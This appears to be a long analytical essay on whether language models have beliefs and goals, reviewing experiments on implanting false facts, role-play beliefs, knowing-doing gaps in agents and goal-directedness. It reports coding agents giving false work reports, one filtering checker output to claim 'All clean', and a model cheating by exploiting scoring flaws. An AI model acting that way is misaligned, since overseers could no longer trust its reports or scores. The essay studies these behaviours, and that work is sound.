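If a probe can detect the implanted facts, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves them. Slocum and colleagues found that a stricter probe responded partly to how "normal" a text seemed. Their synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. Success in implanting false facts about later events is the least impressive, because the model had no information against them and found many of them plausible before any training.

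A model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The rates may therefore be higher than they would be if all responses were counted.

#### Saying it and using it

Both the number and the variety of documents mattered. The model usually began to favour a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had produced them. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as models trained on more varied documents, but it used the fact much less in related tasks. The model needed examples from many contexts to use the fact in those tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues found the same separation between defining a concept and applying it.

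#### Why some facts stayed brittle

The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems and revised its estimate of how easily astronomers would find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. On the dispositional account, this is an in-between case of belief.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has already learned. Its training text contains far more that contradicts a false law of gravity than contradicts an obscure golfing story. The probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before the implant predicted how well the implant would take, accounting for nearly 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Adding more documents also helped most with the egregious facts. A further explanation is that the documents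 can't rewrite all of gravity's consequences for orbits, tides and falling objects, and those they leave unchanged still support the true law.

Their robustness test raises a problem because the fifth of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* requires the model's responses to stay stable unless evidence against the claim turns up. A debater who points out real contradictions is offering such evidence. A cook who still insists on 450°F after several burnt cakes has a belief but regulates it badly. Resisting bare pressure, such as "Are you sure?", is a better sign of belief than resisting good arguments.

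### Facts supplied in the instructions

Training on documents is slow because each new fact needs another training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a special part of its instructions. They did this because safety researchers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it would help if they could give it that belief.

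Researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and hundreds of documents for each. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on these documents, with a statement of the relevant fact before each one. They then gave the model facts that had not appeared in its training, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked it to plan an itinerary for visitors to Canada's capital and to estimate the city's elevation in metres.

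Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as a success only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the instructions as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. The second condition matters because the original model often went along with a false fact while noting where it came from. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. When a user told it twice that reliable sources disagreed, the trained model abandoned the fact more often than a model trained on documents about a single fact.

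The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's mid-calculation activity into the words it points towards. When the original model processed answers based on a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, they came up about as rarely as they did for true facts. This is some evidence that the training had changed more than the model's choice of words.

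In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. The success rate rose, but successes became harder to interpret. Phrases like "the provided facts state" had been a useful sign that the model was only complying, and the training now rewarded leaving them out. They warn that such training could remove this sign without changing how much the model believes the fact. The model could learn to mimic belief, and the original measure would become less informative as the mimicry improved.

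The most important limitation they admit is that they measured only changes in behaviour for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. They say that behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes such a fact or is going along with what it was told, so they don't claim that it has these beliefs. In early trials with scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, their method did no better than ordinary instructions containing the same text.

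People can comply with an instruction without believing what it implies. An employee who has orders to treat every caller as a customer may do so perfectly without thinking that they all are. Her behaviour differs from a believer's only where the orders don't apply, such as when she tells a friend about her day. A model's instructions apply to its whole session, so a tester has fewer chances to observe such a difference. Removing a fact from the instructions makes the behaviour based on it disappear, but this would also happen if the model had believed the fact because it read it there.

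### Claims made in a role

Role-playing is another way to separate what a model says from what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play people from the past. A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance scientists of his day thought existed, although the same model normally says it does not exist.

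The study used ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. For each one, another model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have accepted and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Because both sets are false, any difference between them should come from the role and not from the facts. The study used Llama 3.3 70B as its main model and repeated key parts with Qwen 3 8B.

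The researchers used four methods to get the model to take on a role. They described the character in the instructions, listed up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life without naming the person, or trained the model on 300 answers in character. The fourth method, Open Character Training, is more thorough and trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on reflections in the character's voice.

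For comparison, the researchers included models with **emergent misalignment**, an effect in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad output, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. These models had no historical character to play. The researchers tested them on other false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

They measured three things:

1. A probe gave each statement a score, on a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They recorded how far the role or training moved the score of a false claim.
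2. They put the claim in the model's own mouth and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded how often the model stood by it.
3. They asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and recorded how often the model reasoned from it.

Given only instructions to play a role, the model answered every question about its identity in character. After training on in-character answers, it did so 98.4 percent of the time. The table gives the results for Llama.

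| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment (other claims) | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on in-character answers usually took back the claim when challenged, often while staying in character. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because when a claim was true and the person would also have believed it, the model stood by it 64.9 percent of the time. The role still had some effect, since the model defended only 0.5 percent of the false claims that the person would have rejected.

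The model trained with Open Character Training defended its character's false beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own false claims, but its probe score moved less than half as far. On a narrow dispositional account, based only on behaviour, the model meets many of the conditions for holding its character's beliefs. A representationalist would want to know why so little changed inside the model. Sturgeon and colleagues admit that the probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than to whether the model takes it to be true, so the mismatch between behaviour and probe score could also come from the probe.

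The two kinds of evidence agreed to some extent on individual statements. The character-trained models had about a 7 percent chance of defending a claim with a low probe score and about a 27 percent chance of defending one with a high score. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

A model's fluency in a role is very weak evidence that it believes what it says. The assertion about the aether belongs to the character, and whether anything beyond the character holds it depends on how the model responds when someone challenges it or sets a task that relies on it. The results also count against assuming that a model in a role never believes what it says. Some kinds of training made the claims persist, and a listener couldn't have told from the statement alone which kind of training the model had received.

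### Beliefs that should survive an argument

People hold some beliefs so firmly that losing an argument doesn't shake them. Someone who can't answer a sceptic still believes that she has hands. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for something comparable in language models. They call a belief **core** if many other beliefs depend on it. The belief that two and two make four is core because all counting and measurement depend on it. They distinguish this from certainty, since someone may be sure what she had for breakfast although hardly any of her other beliefs depend on it.

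They chose five claims: that two and two make four, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They admit that the last is the least central. They began each conversation with a false statement, and once the model had corrected it, they tried four kinds of pressure in varying orders:

- They appealed to the relationship, saying for example that friends trust each other.
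- They questioned whether the model could know anything, since it can't check its sources.
- They turned the model's earlier concessions against it.
- They argued about the standards of the argument itself.

None of these gives any evidence about Spain or the Moon, so a model with core beliefs should have ignored them. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in if it accepted the false statement or openly suspended judgement.

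They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Some of the older ones gave in quickly. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted Barcelona as the capital after agreeing that they and the user were friends. GPT-4o said its convictions were statistical products of its training data, then called the user's claim about a fake Moon landing "reasonable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped maintaining that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4.

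Some newer models resisted longer and withstood pressure that had worked on their predecessors. In material accompanying an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 maintained their positions on all five subjects. The later version says only that the claims weren't protected in every case. It concludes that these five claims didn't function as core beliefs under the tested conditions, but leaves open whether the models have any core beliefs.

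Even this conclusion depends on how much one successful attack proves. Sokol and colleagues searched for a line of conversation that would work and stopped when they found it. A belief could be like Manley and Wasserman's concrete block, which is sturdy but would break if struck at one weak point. It would be more informative to run a hundred varied conversations and compare how often the model gives up the round Earth with how often it gives up something trivial. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the central claims were any easier to dislodge than peripheral ones.

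It is also unclear whether a model that gives in has changed its mind. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line, and some said afterwards that they had known the right answer. The experiments with implanted facts suggest that a model could also give in without changing its mind. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to change a model's position on basic science, and even then it wavered, while a few turns of conversation got some models to produce sentences such as "The Earth is flat". The conversation did not change the models' weights, so whatever they had learned about the Earth was still there.

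A tester could continue the session to find out whether such a concession goes beyond words. Once the agent has agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, she can ask it to book a train for someone who has a meeting at the Spanish parliament. If it books a ticket to Madrid, the concession did not affect how it acted.

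## Testing whether a system acts on what it knows and pursues goals

Guiding action is a central part of a belief's dispositional profile. It matters even more when people describe a system as able to act. If an agent can list every reason to leave a folder alone but deletes it anyway, that information has not helped the user.

A **knowing-doing gap** is a system's failure to act on information that it can state or that its internal states carry. To show that a wrong action reflects such a gap, the tester has to show that the information was available at that moment, that the agent had an aim to which it mattered, and that a better action was open to it. The aim matters because, as Geach pointed out, how someone acts on a belief depends on what they want. A man who walks onto ice he knows is thin may want a swim. Games are convenient for these tests because the tester sets the aim and can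 calculate the best move.

### Pressing the same buttons again

In one such game, a player faces several buttons. Each pays a random amount of money with its own average, which the player doesn't know. She wants the largest total from a fixed number of presses. If she keeps pressing the button that has paid best so far, she may miss a better one, but trying the others may earn her less. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

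The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, gives each button a value and picks the highest:

*value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)*

Here *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as she learns more about the button. Suppose she has made 20 presses:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
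|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

Green has the worst average, but the rule picks it because two presses are too few to judge it by. A button she has never pressed has an infinite value, so under the rule she tries every button once before repeating any.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B, a Google model with published weights, play 64 of these games for 50 presses each. They told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of every button and act on the results. The model's arithmetic was only approximate, so they counted its working as correct if the button it ranked highest was also highest in the true calculation. They called a press optimal if the model chose the button with the highest value, and greedy if it chose the best of the buttons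 it had already tried when an untried one was better.

The model's working was correct 87 percent of the time according to the main text, and 89 percent according to an appendix. After correct working, the model stayed with a familiar button (the greedy choice) 58 percent of the time and followed the rule it had just applied (the optimal choice) 21 percent of the time. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64 percent. With either figure, the greedy choice was more than twice as common as the optimal one.

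The definitions make this gap narrower than it sounds. If the player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best of all, so a press can count as greedy only while some button remains untried. The model's main failing was therefore that it pressed too few new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it try each one at the start, it did almost as well as the rule.

It is also debatable how much the model knew. In the paper's example, the model gives the untried buttons an infinite value and adds that it will explore them later. It then names green, which it has already pressed seven times, as the button with the highest value. The mistake appears in the written reasoning, before the model acts. The model had the information it needed, but arguably did not yet know which button had the highest value.

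Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 by reinforcing reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards. Both versions lost less reward than before, and the smallest tried 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from about 50 to 70 percent. They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the larger model, which they had not trained this way. They infer the narrowing from the smaller models exploring more and earning more reward. Gemma2 dates from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current models.

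### Inferring what an agent values

In the button game, the researchers supplied both the aim and the rule for pursuing it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*) instead tried to estimate an agent's beliefs and values separately, then check whether its actions were consistent with the two combined. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, in a small text maze where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The agent received the whole map before every move, so it didn't have to remember anything. The researchers collected 200 runs, with 3,194 moves in total.

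They estimated its beliefs by training probes on the model's activations, one each for the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. In separate runs, they asked the model questions about the map, such as whether there was a wall to its left.

For its values, they used **inverse reinforcement learning**. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds behaviour that earns them. The inverse method starts with behaviour and works out which rewards would make sense of it, much as someone who sees a commuter walk past two cafés to reach a third can infer that she prefers the third. Okcu and colleagues assumed that the agent tends to choose moves that lead to states it values:

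*P(move) = e<sup>v(move)</sup> ÷ the sum of e<sup>v</sup> over all four moves*

Here *v* is the value of the state that a move leads to. If moving right leads to a state worth 1 and the other moves lead to states worth 0, the agent should move right about 48 percent of the time. In practice, the researchers start from the moves the agent made and adjust the values to make those moves as probable as possible.

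Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire let the same behaviour fit many different pairs. Okcu and colleagues reduce this freedom by taking the beliefs from the activations and only the values from the choices. They can then calculate a belief–action gap:

*gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made*

Both expected values depend on where the agent believes it is, not on where it actually is. Suppose a probe indicates that the agent assigns an 80 percent chance to being in cell A and a 20 percent chance to being in cell B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving up is worth 1 from either cell. An agent that moves up therefore has a gap of 0.6. An agent that moves right has no gap, even if it is actually in B, because it made the best move given its belief.

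The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model wrote any reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. But after reasoning, the probes identified the agent's exact cell in the maze in only 13.1 percent of unfamiliar states, down from 34.8 percent, and their accuracy on the key fell from 100 to 89.5 percent. On these measurements, reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to what it believed and valued without making its beliefs more precise.

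The estimated values are the weak point. In held-out states, they predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made after it, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Wrong values can make a move look inconsistent even though it served the agent's real aims, if it had any. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may partly reflect a difference in scale.

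A control experiment in a four-room maze gives firmer support for a gap between the information in an agent's activations and the moves it makes. Okcu and colleagues predicted 45.4 percent of the agent's own moves when they fitted values to those moves, and 96 percent of the best possible moves when they fitted values to those instead, using the same activations. The activations therefore carried plenty of information about good moves, though some of the difference may arise because good moves follow a more regular pattern than the agent's did.

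#### Changes of mind without a change of belief

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They compared these changes with the model's answers to six questions about its current state. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with an answer switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed right.

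In three other cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to give a rate. The question may also have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't used in choosing its move, just as the electro-fink makes a wire live only when something touches it.

### Right facts, wrong action

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is a larger study of systems that leave no reasoning to inspect. It tested fourteen "System One" models, which receive a list of possible actions and return a probability for each in a single step. Developers have begun to offer these models, which are fast and cheap enough to run that an agent's harness can consult one at every turn. The study also tested three ordinary language models used in the same way and, for comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model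 that reasons before it answers.

They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. For each, a system received the goal, the history and every permitted action, and had to choose the next action. It also answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. These came in separate requests with the same text, so answering them couldn't help it choose an action. The table gives the results for six systems.

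| System | Right action | Every fact right | Wrong action when every fact was right | Share of wrong actions with every fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.4% | 94.3% | 10.5% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 88.8% | 17.2% | 80.9% |
| JEV | 76.3% | 83.3% | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Torchcast-27B | 67.8% | 85.8% | 29.5% | 78.7% |
| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 64.0% | 37.4% | 55.6% |

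Li and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that most wrong actions follow correct reading and that this share tends to be higher in more accurate systems. But a system that nearly always reads correctly will take most of its wrong actions after reading correctly, whatever causes them. GPT-6.1 Sol got every fact right in 94.3 percent of situations. If misreading made no difference to its choices, about 94 percent of its wrong actions would have followed correct reading, and the real figure was lower. Reading mattered a good deal, since the system chose wrongly 29.9 percent of the time when it had missed a fact, compared with 10.5 percent when it hadn't.

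The fourth column is a better measure of a knowing-doing gap, but the questions may have left out a fact that the decision depended on. For example, a cook can know what is in the fridge and what the recipe requires, yet choose the wrong pan because nobody told her that the hob is induction.

#### Situations in which the facts settle the action

To remove this doubt, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the answers to the questions were enough to determine the right action. Each came with four numbered rules and a default, and the system had to apply the first rule whose condition held. For a delivery company, the first rule might be to offer a refund if the parcel is lost, and the second to send a replacement if it is damaged. The history established the four facts that the rules depended on, mixed with four irrelevant ones.

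JEV, a System One model from TypeSafe AI, answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. Given only a list of those facts, it also applied the rules correctly and chose the right action every time. But when it had to both find the facts in the history and apply the rules to them, it chose the right action only 79.1 percent of the time.

In nearly all of its 251 wrong actions, JEV responded to something true. In 125 it applied a later rule whose condition also held and skipped an earlier one, and in 103 it responded to a fact that no rule mentioned. Adding a summary of the relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97.4 percent, while a summary of irrelevant facts in the same form lowered it to 75.1 percent. With its own earlier answers as the summary, JEV reached 96.8 percent, so it had already been able to supply the facts it needed.

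Other systems went wrong for different reasons. Removing the irrelevant facts raised the accuracy of Cloudflare's model Clef by 33 points, which suggests that those facts had been distracting it from the rules. Gemma-4-31B had no gap and chose correctly 99.1 percent of the time from the history alone. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly 92.8 percent of the time, but it had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of its 86 mistakes, so most of them weren't failures to act on what it had read. The same wrong action can call for a shorter history, a summary or a model that reads more accurately, and an engineer couldn't tell which from the action score alone.

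Li and colleagues edited one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the edited records correctly. Yet across 83 sets of matched cases, they switched to the new action only 22 percent (Clef) to 57 percent (Qwen3.8-27B) of the time. In the backup example, the equivalent would be an agent that reports half the tables missing and then deletes the originals. Someone who said this agent knew about the missing tables would be right about what it could report, but she couldn't trust it to act on that information.

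### Whether stronger models have smaller gaps

Li and colleagues found that the more accurate systems less often acted wrongly after getting every fact right. The rate was 37.4 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even the lower figure overstates the problem, because the answer key was sometimes too strict. The researchers calculated the consequences of each move marked wrong in the simulated environments. Of the moves marked wrong that GPT-6.1 Sol made after getting the facts right, 34 percent in the household tasks, 64 percent in a grid world and 96 percent in cooking games were as good as the official answer.

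GPT-6.1 Sol is a stronger model than the fast systems and also reasons before choosing, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more. Okcu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning helps, but they tested only one model. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap at only one model size, though they found that size changed the kind of mistake. The smallest version of Gemma2 copied the most frequent action in the history 96 percent of the time, even when another action had earned a higher reward. The largest did so 14 percent of the time, but tended to stick with the best action it had found so far.

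Torchcast-27B's results suggest that the gap may not close by itself as models improve at reading. It answered the factual questions better than any other System One model, but made worse choices than several systems that read less well. Some situations also seem to be hard for all systems. In the same 141 situations, all 14 of the fast systems that Li and colleagues counted as competent got every fact right but chose wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in 40 percent of these.

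### Changing the means, the wording and the obstacles

These experiments take the agent's aim from the instructions or infer it from the agent's choices, which leaves open whether the agent really pursues that aim. In 1890 the American psychologist William James used iron filings and Romeo to contrast following a fixed path with varying the path to reach a fixed end. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone puts a card in between, they press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round.

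A tester can treat an agent the same way. Suppose an agent's instructions are to keep the customer data safe, and it normally does so by running a copy command. She can change several things:

- **The means.** She removes the copy command but leaves another program that would do the job.
- **The wording.** She replaces "keep the data safe" with "make sure we never lose a customer record".
- **The obstacles.** She fills the second machine's disk, so that the agent has to free some space or find another place for the copy.
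- **The link between means and end.** She tells the agent that somebody will wipe the second machine at noon. The usual command still works, but it no longer protects anything.

The last change is the most informative. An agent that runs the command anyway was following a routine, while one that looks for a safer place for the data behaves as if the data mattered. The tester should also check that the agent stops looking once it has a good copy, as someone who wanted one would.

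In Schmied and colleagues' button game, an apparently trivial change of wording affected how much Gemma2 27B explored. It tried 65 percent of the ten buttons when they were identified by colour and almost 90 percent when they were identified by number, although the instruction to maximise the total reward was the same. A player who wanted the reward would have no reason to explore less when the buttons had colours instead of numbers.

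#### Being able and being willing

An agent that gives up at an obstacle may lack the skill to get past it, so success alone is a poor measure of whether it has a goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness relative to what a model can do. In their view, what measures it is whether the model is willing to use a capability that it has. A simple formula captures the idea:

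*goal-directedness = (score achieved − score with no aim) ÷ (score its abilities allow − score with no aim)*

For example, a company asks an agent to find the cheapest of ten suppliers. Separate tests show that the agent can look up any supplier's price and pick the lowest from a list. If it used both abilities fully, it would save £100 on each order compared with choosing at random. But it checks only four suppliers and saves £60, which gives a score of 0.6. Better arithmetic wouldn't help this agent, because it could already have checked the other six suppliers and didn't.

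Everitt and colleagues tested models on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. They don't consider this purely a fault, because many ethical principles require people to avoid certain means, even to a good end. An agent that could find a lower price by reading a competitor's private files, but doesn't, would also score below 1. Researchers therefore need to explain a low score before taking it as evidence that the agent has no goal.

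In customer service situations where the right action was to use a tool, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote back to the customer instead 16.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to caution rather than misreading. Their scoring counts it as a mistake, but a bank might prefer an agent that sometimes checks when it doesn't need to.

#### Stating an aim and pursuing it

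The household tasks in Li and colleagues' study give reason to doubt that we can learn an agent's goals just by asking what it is trying to do. The researchers asked systems to name the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink. In 37 percent of JEV's 183 wrong actions, it had every fact right and had also named the right sub-goal in a separate request.

GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, naming the official sub-goal only 35.2 percent of the time but choosing the right action in 95.3 percent of the same situations. It may have divided the task into steps differently from the researchers. It may also have had the kind of skill Ryle described, acting intelligently without first consulting a statement of what to do. Either way, a wrong answer about an agent's aims is weak evidence that its behaviour has no direction, and answering correctly doesn't guarantee that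 the behaviour is directed.

Success is also poor evidence of which goal an agent has. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They think success becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. They are equally wary of claims that AI systems are scheming, for which the evidence is limited and often anecdotal. Judging whether a system has its official goal, or whether it is scheming, requires tests in which the official goal and the suspected one lead to different actions.

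### One goal behind many outputs

Goldstein and Levinstein worry that language models may be too unstable to have goals. They consider the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of the planning that beliefs and desires require.

Okcu and colleagues' experiments show how easily the maze agent's choices can shift. They took the map from one decision and added reasoning the model had written for another, which had led to a different move. When made to choose, the model gave the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning a probability of about 60 to 67 percent, and its original move for that map only 13 to 17 percent. In a separate test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and it switched 62.5 percent of the time even when that probability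 was 95 percent or more. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 percent of cases.

An agent's choice can change while its goal stays the same. The agent's instruction was still to reach the exit, so the added sentence may only have changed its estimate of the best route. Similarly, a driver who takes a wrong turning on a passenger's confident advice still wants to get home. But she would normally turn round when the road ended at a beach, and the model had the whole map in its text. Testing whether the agent kept its goal would require letting the run continue to see whether it recovers.

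Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, lies behind varied outputs. On this view, the outputs are different means to the same aim. A model that argues for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next could be pleasing two different people. Since almost any output could fit the suggestion, a tester needs to derive predictions from it before seeing the results.

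Suppose a manager writes that she really hopes last night's backup worked, but the log shows that it failed. An agent that aimed to please her in the moment would have a reason to play down the failure, while one that aimed to serve her interests would report it plainly. A tester could vary how much the manager seems to hope for good news while keeping the log the same. If the agent's reports became more positive the more she seemed to hope, that would be evidence that it aims to please, and the tester could then check whether the same pattern appears in tasks about medicine, code and travel.

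GPT-6.1 Sol's extra messages to customers don't fit the simplest version of the idea, because someone who has just confirmed a change to her booking is unlikely to enjoy being asked about it again. A defender could say that the model's real aim is to avoid complaints, which would explain the messages. But that is a different goal, which leads to different predictions and needs its own test. Someone who proposes a new goal after each result that doesn't fit isn't using a goal to explain the model's behaviour.

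### Long tasks and what they leave open

The failures so far concern single choices or short games. Against them stands the fact that agents now complete long pieces of work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a **time horizon**. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve of roughly this form:

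*P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 8 hours and *b* equal to 1, a model would succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model may need much more or less time.

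Sustained success of this kind is hard to reconcile with a knowing-doing gap in which every lapse ruins the task. If a task took 50 steps, and an agent failed to act on its information at one step in ten with no chance to recover, it would finish only about 0.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues' results suggest that agents can do much better because they can recover from most mistakes. In the household tasks, between 86 and 90 percent of the competent fast systems' wrong actions added at most one step. An agent that opens the wrong drawer can close it and open the next. It may therefore have a noticeable gap at each step and still complete the work, unless it makes a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

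Finishing a long task is evidence that an agent keeps pursuing a goal through many changes in its methods and obstacles, which is what the test of Romeo and the filings is meant to detect. It is weaker evidence of what that goal is. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Cheating means getting a passing score in a way that the task didn't allow, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

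The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller one, but choosing between them doesn't settle what the model was trying to do. Several explanations fit a cheating attempt equally well:

- The model was pursuing a high score and treated the task as a means to it.
- It was trying to do the task and took the scoring program as the definition of success.
- Training had rewarded it for passing tests, and it repeated methods that had worked, with no stable aim beyond the step in hand.

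In Anscombe's terms, the model may have acted intentionally under the description "passing the check" but not under "solving the problem". The score is the same either way. A tester could explain the flaw to the model and say that exploiting it will count as failure. A model that had misunderstood the task should then do it properly. She could also remove the scoring program but keep the task, so that a model that cared only about the score would have no reason to do the work. If the model still cheats in the same way when cheating no longer earns a pass, habit becomes the best explanation.

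## A coding agent judged from start to finish

Suppose an online shop uses a language model agent to prepare its software releases, and an engineer there says that "the agent knows the payment test fails and wants to fix the code". Nobody has run the tests in this section on a real agent, and the numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

The shop's software has a bug that adds the delivery charge twice. Under the written specification, a £20 order with £3 delivery should cost £23, but customers would pay £26. An automated test compares the two totals and fails. At the start of each run, the harness gives the agent the specification, a log of all test results, and an instruction to prepare tonight's release without overcharging anyone. The agent can read and edit files, run tests and publish the release.

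### Splitting the claim into terms

"The agent" here means the whole assembly during one session. Every run starts a new session from the same model, harness and text, so the runs are interchangeable.

"Knows the payment test fails" implies at least these dispositions:

1. The agent reports the failure in its summary of the work.
2. It puts off the release and opens the payment files.
3. It does neither merely out of habit, when the test has passed.
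4. It responds in these ways however someone words the request or lays out the log.
5. It concludes that customers would pay too much.

"Wants to fix the code" implies others:

6. When it could either repair the code or change the test, it repairs the code.
7. It repairs the code even if the test will still fail afterwards.
8. It tries something else if a repair doesn't work, and stops once the total is right.

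The second disposition doesn't specify what the agent does with the payment files. Repairing the code and changing the test would both show that the agent had registered the failure, so the criterion for belief doesn't depend on which it wants to do.

The engineer also has to make sure that the failing test determines what the agent should do. Li and colleagues give a way to check this without running a model. The tester groups all situations in which the factual questions have the same correct answers, then looks for an action that is right in all of them. If no action is, knowing those facts isn't enough to choose well. For example, if some logs also showed that the payment provider was down for maintenance, the right response might be to wait and run the test again, so the engineer leaves such logs out.

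### Whether the agent knows that the test fails

She runs the agent 200 times with the log in which the payment test fails and 200 times with a control log in which it passes. In each run, the agent either delays the release to open the payment files or publishes immediately.

| | Opened the payment files first | Published straight away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails, agent reports it | 126 | 54 | 180 |
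| Test fails, agent doesn't report it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Test passes | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The agent reported the failure in 90 percent of the failing runs and hardly ever reported one in the control runs. That is good evidence for the first disposition, but it doesn't establish what the agent believes. An agent may produce a correct report by only repeating a line of the log, and a wrong report may come from misreading or from a habit of ending on good news. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that agents had given developers during real projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In a related case, an agent filtered the output of a checking program down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.

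The engineer therefore looks at what the agent did. It opened the payment files first in 132 of the 200 failing runs (66 percent) and in 40 of the 200 control runs (20 percent).

The control matters because agents often do work that nobody requested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes frequent "scope creep" in training, where the model added fixes, tests and new files without being asked. An agent with this habit might open the payment files whatever the log showed. If it had also done so in 66 percent of the control runs, the failing test would have made no difference. Instead, about 40 of the 132 actions would probably have happened anyway, and the failing test accounts for the other 92 or so.

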